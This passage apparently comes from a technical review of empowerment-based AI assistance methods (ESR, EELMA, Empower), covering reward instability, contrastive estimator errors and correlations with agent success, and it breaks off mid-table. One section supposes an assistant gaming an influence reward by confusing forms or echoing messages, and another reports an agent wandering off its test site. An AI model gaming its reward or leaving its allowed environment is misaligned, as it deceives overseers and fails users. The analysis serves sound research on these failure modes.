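In both of ESR's experiments, the assistant learned from a reward calculated by contrastive networks that were still being trained. Errors in the networks cause errors in the reward, which change how the assistant acts and so change the data the networks train on next. Myers and colleagues did not study this feedback loop systematically, so much of the evidence comes from related methods.

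### A reward that keeps changing

The human's influence changes as the assistant's behaviour changes. But the replay buffer still holds records of the assistant's earlier behaviour, so the networks learn a mixture of the old and new influence.

The reward for a behaviour can change with the mix of old and new records, even when the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a human picks the left or right door with equal probability. The assistant used to block the right door just after the human chose, so the human always ended up in the left room. Now it leaves both doors open. If 10% of the records come from the new behaviour, the best possible networks for these records give that behaviour an average reward of 0.37 nats. The reward rises to 0.49 nats when half the records are new and to 0.69 nats when all of them are.

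A changing reward is harder for the reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from than a fixed one, because the algorithm predicts total future reward partly from its own earlier predictions, which it learned from older versions of the reward. Recomputing the rewards of stored steps with the latest networks does not immediately correct those predictions.

Myers and colleagues call ESR "on-policy", meaning that the assistant has to learn by trial and error. The term usually describes algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data. Learning that way would avoid the lag but require more interaction with the human. Myers and colleagues suggest that off-policy evaluation, which uses old data to estimate how a new policy would perform, might reduce the number of trials.

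The loop may also correct overestimates better than underestimates. The assistant seeks out situations the networks overrate and collects data there that can correct the mistake, but it tends to stay away from situations they underrate, so those mistakes persist. Better networks may not solve this. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. When the collector was shallow and explored poorly, the deep learner did about as badly as the shallow one.

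The human may also be learning while the assistant trains. If the human settles into a habit, the reward falls, because a predictable human has little measured influence. The assistant's algorithm receives the same drop in reward as it would if the assistant had got in the way. Myers and colleagues say they will also study a human who learns alongside the assistant, but they do not identify any of their published results as coming from such a run.

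### One sampled future per reward

ESR calculates each reward from a single later state, so two identical steps can receive very different rewards. This noise matters more when each action has less influence. If the average influence $I$ is small, the standard deviation of the reward is about $\sqrt{2I}$, so it takes roughly $200/I$ independent samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the average.

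The table applies this, without $\beta$, to the person who chooses at every step which of two rooms to be in next. Both rooms are equally likely.

| $\gamma$ | Average influence of one choice | Standard deviation | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 nats | 0.1 nats | 40,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 nats | 0.01 nats | 4 million |

A neural network can pool data from similar situations, so it doesn't need this many samples for each one. But the noise grows with the horizon, and Theorem 3.1 applies only to long horizons.

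Averaging the reward over several later states from the same episode would help a little by reducing the noise from choosing $K$ at random. The noise from the human's actions, the assistant's actions and the environment would remain, because each episode records only one future.

### A reward without the sampling

To derive the averaged reward mentioned earlier, which needs no sampled future, Myers and colleagues assume that the vectors $\psi(g)$, taken over all the later states in the data, follow a standard normal distribution. Write $\phi$ and $\phi'$ for the vectors of the present situation with and without the human's action. At the optimum,

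$$\frac{P(g \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g)} = C_1 e^{\phi^\top\psi(g)}$$

With this ratio as a weight, an average over the states that follow the situation becomes an average over all states:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = C_1(\phi-\phi')^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{\psi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[e^{\phi^\top\psi}\,\psi\right]$$

Multiplying the standard normal density by $e^{\phi^\top\psi}$ gives a normal density centred on $\phi$, scaled by $e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}$. The average of $\psi$ under that density is $\phi$, so

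$$\mathbb{E}[r] = C_1 e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}\,(\phi-\phi')^\top\phi$$

Myers and colleagues suggest this version when the reward is very noisy or the horizon is long. They attribute its weaker results to the extra structure it requires of the representations, but give no numbers.

One weakness in the formula could contribute to instability. The weights must average to 1, so $C_1 e^{\|\phi\|^2/2}$ should equal 1 in every situation. Trained networks will only approximate this, and the exponential magnifies their errors. If $\|\phi\|^2$ is 6 when it should be 4, the reward is 2.7 times too large.

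Second, the assumption cannot hold exactly for both networks if the human has any influence. It implies that the futures after each human action follow a normal distribution centred on that action's $\phi$. When the action is unknown, the futures follow a mixture of these distributions. But an optimal $\phi'$ would require them to follow a single normal distribution of the same width. This is possible only if every action has the same $\phi$, in which case the human's choice of action has no influence on the future.

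### What the batch size limits

InfoNCE gives two estimates of information, and batch size affects them differently. One is calculated from the loss by adding $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs in a batch, to the average log probability that the network assigns to the true future. A log probability is never above zero, so this estimate cannot exceed $\ln N$, as *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows. With 256 pairs in a batch, the limit is 5.5 nats, or 8 bits.

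*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) tested this estimate with optimal scores on variables whose true mutual information was known. When the batch was small and the mutual information was large, the estimate varied little but was far too low.

ESR uses the scores themselves, which can be any size. The best possible scores equal the log ratio up to an offset at any batch size, so $\ln N$ does not limit ESR's reward. But batch size can still affect how well the networks learn those scores.

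Suppose the true future is $e^{10}$ times more likely given the present state than it is in general, and $e^{10.5}$ times more likely given the human's action as well. Ratios this large are plausible in a five-by-five grid with ten blocks, which has about 49 million arrangements. The human's action contributes 0.5 nats, but a network can pick out the true future in most batches without using the action. The table shows how much learning the action's effect improves the log probability of the true future, if each mismatched future contributes its average amount to the denominator.

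| Pairs in a batch | Improvement from learning the action's effect |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0045 nats |
| 4,096 | 0.064 nats |
| 65,536 | 0.35 nats |

With batches of 256 pairs, learning the part of the score that ESR needs reduces the loss very little. Larger batches make the matching task harder, so the human's action matters more for finding the right match.

Small batches can also make training unstable. *ML-PWS* (2025), which concerns mutual information between experimental time series, explains that the denominator of the loss is an average over a limited sample. Noise in this average enters the gradients.

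*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes a modified objective, InfoNCE-anchor, that recovers the ratios consistently. It produced the best results yet on benchmarks for estimating mutual information, but did not improve representations for self-supervised learning. Most users of contrastive learning only want good representations, so their success with InfoNCE is weak evidence that its numerical values are accurate enough to serve as a reward.

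### Why the estimate can be negative

Each loss-based estimate is a lower bound on the information it measures, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference. Suppose the situation with the human's action carries 3.0 nats about the future and the situation without it carries 2.5, so the true influence is 0.5 nats. Lower bounds of 2.9 and 2.0 would give 0.9, which is too high, and bounds of 2.4 and 2.45 would give −0.05, which is too low. The difference between two learned scores is not a bound either, because each score can be too high or too low.

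Song and colleagues got negative averages from EELMA, their adaptation of ESR's estimator for language-model agents. Failed login attempts, for example, averaged −0.094 bits. An action's true influence, averaged over the futures that follow it, can't be negative, so the −0.094 must come from error. Song and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound that fell below zero because of approximation errors or limited samples, but it isn't a lower bound, because EELMA subtracts one score from another.

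Some of that error may be an offset. EELMA's loss trains the model only to identify which future followed a situation, so it leaves out the second task that ESR uses to control the offsets. Larger batches alone do not guarantee that the offsets vanish, although Song and colleagues say they do as the number of mismatched futures grows. The optimal score can still include an arbitrary function of the situation, as *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes.

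### How much the estimates vary between runs

Myers and colleagues show a training curve on which the estimated information soon becomes positive, but it provides little evidence about stability because it covers only one example. That example had five blocks according to the text and ten according to the caption. To visualize the representations, they also reduced the vectors from 100 entries to 3, so the example may not reflect how the full-sized estimator behaves.

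The paper averages its reward curves over 20 runs but doesn't report how much the estimated influence varied between runs. It also doesn't compare batch sizes or horizons for sampling the later state. The greedy ablation changed only how the assistant discounted its rewards. Each run took about 5 to 10 hours, so testing four batch sizes with four horizons, five times each, would take 400 to 800 hours of computing.

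Song and colleagues give some evidence about variation between runs. They trained EELMA three times on the same records of web-browsing agents, so a changing policy could not have caused any differences. On tasks in a shop's administration site, the estimates were:

| Agent's model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.421 bits | 0.336 bits | 0.328 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.354 bits | 0.342 bits | 0.371 bits |

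o3 ranks higher in the first run, and GPT-4o-mini ranks higher in the other two. This is one of the less stable cases. The standard deviation was about 0.02 bits or less in half of the 12 combinations of model and website.

### When the text encoder collapsed

EELMA also shows how training can fail completely. A pretrained text encoder turns each description of a situation into a vector, and contrastive networks then compare these vectors. Song and colleagues tried four ways of training the encoder on a gridworld with varied, paraphrased descriptions, and compared the resulting estimates with direct calculations.

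| Training of the text encoder | Typical error | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.107 bits | – |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.056 bits | about 3 MB |
| Last two layers | Training collapsed | about 41 MB |
| All layers | Training collapsed | about 382 MB |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. Song and colleagues used corrections of rank 8. At that rank, the correction to a 384-by-384 matrix has 6,144 adjustable numbers instead of 147,456. This lets the encoder adapt to the task while limiting how far it can move from what it learned in pretraining.

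Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to the contrastive loss, which they say is sensitive to which examples are in each batch when the encoder changes quickly. They did not test this explanation, and they note that a different learning rate or batch size might have prevented the collapse. The experiment supports using adapters with a pretrained encoder, but ESR's networks start from random weights, so freezing most of those weights would not make sense.

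### What carries over from contrastive reinforcement learning

Researchers have done more to stabilize contrastive reinforcement learning, the goal-reaching method from which ESR takes its scores. In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) compared many versions of it on simulated robots. They added a log-sum-exp penalty to every loss they tested, and call it essential because InfoNCE performs much worse without it. The penalty exponentiates a situation's scores, adds them up, and pushes the logarithm of the total towards zero, which stops the scores from drifting up or down together.

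ESR might benefit from such a penalty, but it could also distort the reward. If a network is trained only on the row question, a fully enforced penalty turns the score of the true future into its log probability. The differences between such scores would be those in the batch-size table, where 0.5 nats of influence shrinks to 0.0045 in a batch of 256. ESR also trains on the column question, which counteracts this, so only an experiment could show how large the distortion would be.

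*Arrive and Survive* (2026) avoids this distortion by estimating each situation's offset from random futures and subtracting it, the correction described earlier for one-directional losses. It also corrects for failures that cut an episode short. Contrastive scores compare only the futures that occurred, so they don't measure how often there was no future to record. Suppose two human actions lead to the same rooms in the same proportions, but one ends the episode half the time. ESR would measure no influence unless the designer included "episode over" as a state.

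Changes to the networks' architecture are easier to adopt. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer, let their largest networks keep improving after the unnormalized ones had levelled off. Wang and colleagues combined layer normalization with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and a smooth activation function called Swish. With all three in place, going from 4 to 64 layers raised the time a simulated humanoid spent near its goal from about 13 steps in 1,000 to 649. ESR's gridworld networks already use Swish (also called SiLU), but Myers and colleagues do not mention layer normalization or residual connections.

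Larger batches made little difference to Wang and colleagues' 4-layer networks but helped more as the networks got deeper. ESR's gridworld networks have only four layers, so a larger batch might not help much by itself, even though it makes the loss more sensitive to the human's action.

These results apply more directly to ESR's contrastive networks than to the separate algorithm that trains the assistant, such as soft actor-critic. Wang and colleagues found that soft actor-critic did not improve with more than four layers and sometimes got worse. Separately, when the network that chooses actions had 1,024 layers, its loss exploded at the start of training, so they limited it to 512.

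There is less reason to change how ESR compares vectors. Bortkiewicz and colleagues got their best overall results by scoring pairs on the distance between their vectors, but the inner product, which ESR uses, did best with abundant data on a task where a robot pushes a ball. ESR's tasks, moving blocks and carrying onions, may be more like pushing a ball than walking through a maze.

Most of this evidence comes from fast simulators. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' standard experiments ran for 50 million steps, which would take a person acting once per second about 19 months. Training more on each piece of data did not generally make up for having less data. More frequent updates clearly helped in only one of the five environments they tested, and left performance similar or worse in the others.

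Learning from existing recordings would reduce this burden, but the evidence on whether larger networks help there is mixed. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) looked for design choices that make contrastive learning work from recorded robot data, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger networks with layer normalization can help when the input is images. When Wang and colleagues trained on recorded data, increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and helped slightly in the third.

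## Case: measuring language-model agents

EELMA (Song et al., ICML 2026) applies ESR's contrastive estimator to records of language-model agents. It does not train the agents, so it avoids the unstable feedback loop, which arises only when an assistant learns from the estimate. EELMA measures the agent's own influence rather than a human's, but it is the closest test of whether the estimator works on text.

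Song and colleagues wanted to evaluate agents without writing hundreds of tasks. An influence score could reveal abilities that no benchmark covers if agents with more influence are generally better at getting things done, but Theorem 3.1 does not establish that link.

### From text to a score

Each step in a record has a state, such as the text of a web page, and an action, such as clicking a link. EELMA turns these into an estimate as follows:

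1. Pick a step and a later state from the same record, as ESR does.
2. Pass the state, the action and the later state through a pretrained text encoder, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
3. Shrink each vector to 32 numbers with a small trainable network.
4. Feed the state's vector into a network $\phi$, then feed in the sum of the state's and action's vectors. ESR uses separate networks for these two inputs, but EELMA uses the same one.
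5. Feed the later state's vector into a second network, $\psi$, and score each pairing by its inner product.
6. Train the networks with InfoNCE on batches of 256, with later states from other records as the mismatched futures.
7. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the difference over many steps.

The result is the average influence of one action, measured in bits, whereas ESR's objective adds up influence over time. Training takes about four hours on one graphics processor.

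The published formulas leave the scale of the estimate unclear. One version of the loss divides every score by a "temperature", a number that starts at 1 and falls during training, but the formula for the estimate averages the undivided scores. If both formulas are taken literally, a final temperature of 0.5 would halve every estimate. EELMA's average in a small gridworld is 0.149 bits, close to the 0.134 bits from direct counting, so the code may correct for this.

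### Checking the estimates by counting

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two games small enough for direct counting. In a five-by-five gridworld, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a goal among four boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to rearrange four disks on three rods, which allows 81 arrangements. For both games, the researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each later state, and calculated the mutual information from the counts.

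EELMA ranked the states in much the same order as the counts, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. An agent enclosed by fixed boxes had the least influence, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. In the Tower of Hanoi, influence was higher when the disks were spread across the rods than when they were all on one.

The counts only approximate the true influence. If an agent tries each of two actions once and ends up in two different places, counting gives 1 bit, even if the actions did not affect where it ended up. The agreement therefore shows that EELMA can match counting, including some of its errors.

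Counting also fails when the same state has many descriptions. Song and colleagues had a language model reword every observation, then compared the results with counts from the original game states. The table gives the root-mean-square error in bits.

| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

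Counting treats each wording as a new state. If a wording occurs only once, it has one recorded action and one outcome, so there is no uncertainty for the action to reduce and the estimated influence is zero. In the gridworld, the average estimate from counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011. EELMA avoids this because its encoder can give two descriptions of the same position nearly the same vector.

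An error of 0.048 bits is still more than a third of the gridworld's average influence. The Tower of Hanoi result is also doubtful. An appendix describes a substantial loss of accuracy in this game, where EELMA's estimate averages 0.025 bits with varied wording, compared with 0.295 from counting the original states. The table gives a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits, which conflicts with this shortfall of 0.27 bits because a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average error. The two figures are compatible only if they cover different states or weight them differently.

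The rewording may have contributed to that loss. In one example, the language model replaced the disk numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 with "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first", which makes the arrangement hard to recover. The choice of encoder also matters, but larger encoders are not always more accurate. In the reworded gridworld, the smallest of three encoders, with 22 million parameters, had the lowest error.

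The agents' average estimated influence also fell when Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a smaller gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Rewards fell too. With more boxes or disks, the agents' influence dropped further below capacity, so they used less of the control available to them.

### Influence and success on websites

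WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues used four of these sites: the code-hosting site GitLab, the forum Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, and compared each agent's estimated influence with its discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes.

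The reported correlations on three of the four sites range from 0.83 to 0.94 and are labelled with the symbol for a rank correlation. But with three models, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and with four models and no ties it must be a multiple of 0.2. Ordinary linear correlations across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 reproduce the reported range, so each figure was probably calculated from three points. The table shows these linear correlations, calculated from the published averages, alongside the same calculation for the plain success rate.

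| Site | Influence and discounted reward | Influence and success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

Three data points are very weak evidence of a correlation. With so few, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.94 in either direction about 22% of the time, and at least 0.83 about 38% of the time. The −0.99 for Shopping is based on success counts that were close together, at 24, 28 and 29 out of 187 tasks.

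The link also depends on how one defines success. On Reddit, o3 completed the most tasks of the three models (17%, compared with GPT-4o's 14%) but had the lowest estimated influence (0.39 bits, compared with 0.71). Its discounted reward was lower than GPT-4o's because it took about 20 steps per success, while GPT-4o took about 14. A user who cares more about whether the agent finishes than how quickly would rank o3 above GPT-4o.

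Across the 16 combinations of four models and four sites, the rank correlation between influence and discounted reward was only 0.39. If the 16 points were independent, chance would produce a correlation this strong about 13% of the time. They are not independent, because the same four models appear on every site, so the evidence is weaker still. The correlation is low partly because each estimate reflects the website as well as the agent. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 bits in the shop and 0.36 bits in the shop's administration pages.

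Song and colleagues also compared EELMA with five simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited and how varied its actions were. None of the five had a correlation with reward above 0.16, so EELMA was the best measure they tried, but it was still not reliable.

Song and colleagues found a stronger pooled correlation, 0.71, in τ-bench, where an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers. This figure rests on six points, from three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model in an airline setting and a retail setting. They call it descriptive because it combines a positive relationship in the airline setting with a failure in the retail one.

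All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. In the published WebArena results, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 succeeded on 5% to 17% of the tasks on each site. The relationship could differ for agents that usually succeed. An agent that never gets stuck should have more influence than one that loops between two pages, but if it always takes the obvious best step, it is also predictable, which lowers its measured influence.

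### When mistakes count as influence

In τ-bench's retail setting, smaller models had higher estimated influence despite almost never succeeding. They made many different invalid tool calls, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

Suppose an agent needs to look up a customer's order. A weak agent picks one of eight incorrect order numbers at random, and the system returns an error message that contains the number. The next observation reveals which call the agent made, so its influence one step ahead is 3 bits, even though the call changed none of the orders. A better agent always enters the correct number. Its action is fully predictable from the state, so its influence is 0 bits. Both estimates would be correct, but they would wrongly rank the weak agent above the better one.

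The mutual information itself is high as long as the state includes the text of every error message, so a larger batch or a better encoder would not fix this.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) discourage unproductive actions without using EELMA. They train an agent on its task reward and subtract a penalty whenever an observation repeats an earlier one. They don't reward variety directly because doing so can lead an agent into behaviour that is diverse but irrelevant to the task.

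Their argument that the penalty discourages invalid actions depends on every failed action returning the same message, so that a second failure produces a repeated observation even if the agent tried something different. This assumption fits ALFWorld, the text game used in their experiments, because its responses are standard. It would not hold in the order example, where each error message quotes a different number and so counts as new.

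Estimated influence was unrelated to discounted reward on the WebArena shopping site. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning was the bottleneck there. An agent asked for the price range of a Canon photo printer may reach all the right pages and still give the wrong answer. The agents' influence was already fairly high, which fits this explanation. But their rewards were also nearly equal, between 0.059 and 0.070, which left little variation for any measure to explain.

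On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 43 of its 106 attempts, most often for the real Reddit. This inflated its estimated influence because the outside pages gave it more places to go without helping it finish its tasks. However, including Qwen does not explain most of the weak pooled result in WebArena. Without it, the published averages for the other three models give a rank correlation of about 0.43, compared with 0.39 for all four.

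Someone monitoring an agent should notice when it leaves the test site, whether or not leaving helps with the task. Estimated influence also rose when GPT-4o logged in to the shop's administration pages, with an average of 0.365 bits for typing valid login details and a negative average for invalid ones.

### A later use with recorded robot data

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) later applied EELMA to simulated robotics in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They adapted it to continuous actions as a baseline for their own method, which estimates capacity from recordings. Three of them had also worked on ESR.

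Their version classifies each pairing of a situation and a later state by whether the state really followed. The best possible scores contain the same constant with and without the action, so subtracting one from the other cancels the constant and leaves none of the offsets that EELMA's own loss allows.

The adapted estimator produced reasonable but noisy maps of a maze and a football arena, and captured only the coarser trends. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values in these continuous environments. They also note that such estimators measure recorded behaviour, which may fall far short of what the robot could do.

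One method learns 50 skills that lead to futures as distinct as possible. When a robot arm approaches a block, its estimated influence rises, because it can take the block or leave it. When the arm lifts the block, the estimate falls, because the gripper has to stay closed. The estimate rises again once the arm puts the block down. Progress on a task can therefore temporarily reduce influence.

Garg and colleagues therefore advise against adding empowerment to the reward at each step, which can discourage an agent from leaving a state where it has many options. They instead give the agent a bonus based on the highest empowerment reached at any point in the episode. The agent then benefits from reaching a state with many options and keeps the bonus if it moves on.

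### Using these scores to reward an assistant

ESR rewards influence at each step, so its assistant could face the same problem. A person choosing between two tasks may have more influence than one who is halfway through either, so the assistant can get more reward by keeping the choice open. Rewarding only the highest influence reached in an episode would remove this incentive, but the assistant would then get full reward for freeing the person for a moment and then trapping them.

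EELMA's tests measure influence, which is very different from rewarding it. Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA as a training objective for language-model agents, but leave this to future work. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant with the same target quantity as ESR, but replaces ESR's contrastive networks with an upper bound on the human's influence one step ahead.

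Some agents in EELMA's tests got high scores by making varied mistakes or wandering off, though none were trying to raise their scores. An assistant trained on a human's estimated influence would search for behaviour that raises it. It could make a form confusing, so that the person enters something different each time and gets a different error. It could also repeat the person's last message in each reply. If the person is equally likely to make any of four requests, the repeated message shows which one they made, so their influence on the next text is 2 bits even if the assistant ignores the request.

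Errors in the estimate also matter more when it is used as a reward than when it is used to compare agents. Someone comparing agents can average over thousands of steps, and an error that affects every agent equally does not change their order. An assistant responds to differences between individual situations, so an error of 0.05 bits can hide the benefit of an action that raises the human's influence by 0.03 bits. EELMA's typical error in the gridworld was about this size, even though the agent's behaviour did not change during the measurement.

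A designer could prevent some of these failures by narrowing the state. In the retail example, the later state could be the contents of the order database instead of the conversation, so a failed lookup or an echoed message would not change the state. But the designer would then have to decide which records matter to the person, and a person who only wanted information would appear to have no influence.

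## Case: a coding assistant that stops at decision points

A coding assistant that works like autocomplete has to decide how much to write. If it stops too soon, the programmer has to type the dull parts by hand, and if it goes on too long, it makes choices that the programmer wanted to make. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues train an assistant to write what the programmer would predictably have written next, and then stop.

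Empower targets the same quantity as ESR, the human's effective empowerment, but estimates it differently, without contrastive networks or reinforcement learning. Its results can therefore show whether the target is useful, but they are not evidence that ESR's estimator works.

### Choosing where to stop

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The surprise of a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 100% has 0 bits of surprise, one with 50% has 1 bit, and one with 10% has about 3.3 bits.

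Empower makes its training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at some point.
2. Have an unmodified language model calculate the probability of each token after the cut, given the code before it.
3. Add up the surprise token by token, and keep the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold $\eta$.
4. Fine-tune the assistant to write that continuation when it sees the code before the cut.

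In symbols, the length of the continuation is

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\right\}$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code before the cut and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability for the tokens that follow. The total surprise stays below $\eta$ as long as the probability of the whole continuation is above $2^{-\eta}$.

Suppose a programmer has written `total = 0` and then `for i in range(`. The table shows the tokens that come next in the finished program, with invented probabilities.

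| Next token | Probability | Total surprise | Probability of the whole continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 93% | 0.10 bits | 93% |
| `)` | 98% | 0.13 bits | 91% |
| `:` | 99% | 0.15 bits | 90% |
| new line | 99% | 0.16 bits | 89% |
| `total` | 55% | 1.03 bits | 49% |
| `+=` | 90% | 1.18 bits | 44% |
| `i` | 15% | 3.91 bits | 7% |

For their simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32, which requires a continuation to have a probability of at least 80%. The assistant would learn to finish the line and leave the body of the loop to the programmer. For their study with real programmers, they set $\eta$ to 4, which lowers the threshold to 6.25%. The assistant would then learn to write `total += i` as well, although the model gives the whole continuation a probability of just 7%, which is hardly predictable.

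Because the surprise adds up, the threshold also limits length. If every token has a probability of 99%, the total reaches 0.32 bits after 22 tokens, so the assistant stops there even if the programmer has no decision to make.

The scoring model is the assistant's own model before fine-tuning. It is given the code so far but not the problem the programmer is trying to solve. The assistant isn't given the problem either when it makes suggestions, so the programmer's goal is hidden, as it is in ESR.

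### From influence to surprise

Ellis and colleagues connect this procedure to effective empowerment in three steps. They start with the influence of the human's next token, $\ell^H_{n+1}$, on a later state of the text, $\ell^+$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \ell_{1:n}) = I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

This is the quantity inside ESR's sum, with $\gamma$ set to 0 so that only the next state counts. They then write the mutual information as a difference between two entropies:

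$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The second entropy cannot be negative, so the influence is at most the first entropy. Because of the same bound, a fully predictable human has no influence in ESR.

Calculating this entropy exactly would require the human's true probabilities for every possible token. Ellis and colleagues instead take the one token the human actually wrote and use its surprise under the language model as an estimate:

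$$H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \approx -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Entropy is average surprise, so this estimate is right on average if the model's probabilities match the human's. Otherwise, the average surprise exceeds the entropy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human's probabilities and the model's. A poor model therefore tends to make the assistant stop too early. The same reasoning applies to a continuation of any fixed length, because the surprises of its tokens add up to its total surprise.

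A single sample can still mislead. Suppose 90% of programmers sort a list in ascending order at some point and 10% sort it in descending order. The entropy of this choice is 0.47 bits, so a rule that stops when entropy exceeds 0.32 bits would always stop before it. Empower uses only the token that appears in each training program. The common choice has a surprise of 0.15 bits, which is below the threshold, and the rare one has 3.3 bits. So nine in ten training examples teach the assistant to write the common choice, and one in ten teaches it to stop. Someone who wants the rare choice will probably have to reject or delete a suggestion.

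The derivation shows that the text the assistant learns to write would have given the human little influence. It doesn't show that the assistant maximizes the human's influence, which is what ESR's assistant tries to do. One reason to expect an increase is that the human reaches important choices sooner. Suppose the human faces four tokens with 0.1 bits of influence each, followed by a choice with 2 bits. If the human types all five with $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is 1.66 bits. If the assistant writes the first four, the human reaches the choice immediately and gets the full 2 bits. This gain appears only when $\gamma$ is above 0, and the one-step derivation leaves it out.

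### Is unpredictable text the same as influence?

Here the influence equals its upper bound, the entropy. One step later, the text contains the token that the human has just typed. The later text therefore determines this token, so $H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n})$ is zero. If nobody can delete text, this holds at any horizon, because the token stays in the text.

The equality makes the calculation easy, but it also means the measure cannot distinguish important choices from trivial ones. If a programmer is equally likely to give a variable any of eight names, the choice carries 3 bits and has no effect on what the program does. A choice between `<` and `<=` carries at most 1 bit, although it may decide whether the program works. Typing errors also count as influence, and a rare one counts for a lot.

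ESR needs two scores to tell real control from cases like the slick ice, where a person's moves have no effect. Empower doesn't need the second score because every keystroke in a text editor appears on the screen.

The bound becomes loose if the later state is something other than the raw text. If a formatter turns all single quotation marks into double ones, a programmer who picks between the two at random makes a 1-bit choice that has zero influence on the formatted file. If the state were the program's output, the choice among eight variable names would have no influence either, and the bound of 3 bits would be useless. A designer who wanted to measure influence on what the program does would need to estimate the second entropy or use a method, such as ESR's, that estimates the mutual information directly.

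Predictable choices with serious consequences are a harder problem. Suppose the code has a comment that the next line deletes the old records, and 99% of programmers then write the command to delete them. The entropy is 0.08 bits, so Empower trains the assistant to write the command. The programmer's effective empowerment really is that low, so the approximations don't cause this problem. Capacity would include the option of leaving the records alone even if people rarely chose it.

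### Two simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with language models as the programmer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as assistants. The simulated programmer was Gemma-3-27B-it in one set of tests and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the other.

The training data came from 4,138 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, with one attempted solution for each. A language model wrote the solutions, and Ellis and colleagues kept both those that passed their tests and those that failed. The ICML 2026 abstract describes the method as needing only "offline examples of human-written text", but these experiments did not use any.

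The same model wrote the solutions and later played the programmer. As in the Overcooked experiment, an assistant may have gained from learning the habits of the partner it was tested with. Only the fine-tuned baselines had the same opportunity, not the untrained ones.

Ellis and colleagues ran their tests on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems. They chose its sixth release so that the models were less likely to have seen the problems in training. Each problem has up to 50 rounds. In each round, the assistant suggests some code, the simulated programmer accepts or rejects it, and the programmer then adds up to 10 tokens. The programmer can also declare the program finished.

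Two of the rules favour an assistant that makes short, safe suggestions. The simulated programmer cannot change code once it is in the program, so accepting a bad suggestion does permanent damage. The programmer's instructions also forbid rejecting a suggestion for being minor or short. A real programmer can delete a bad suggestion and may find a stream of trivial ones annoying.

Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with these baselines:

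- SFT-10 and SFT-20 (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) learn to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of the program, wherever that happens to end.
- SFT-RAND learns to write continuations of random lengths, from 1 to 30 tokens.
- Base is the untrained model.
- Base-10 is the untrained model with its suggestions cut off after 10 tokens.

### How often the programs worked

The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test. Standard errors are between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points.

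| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | SFT-20 | SFT-10 | Base-10 | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
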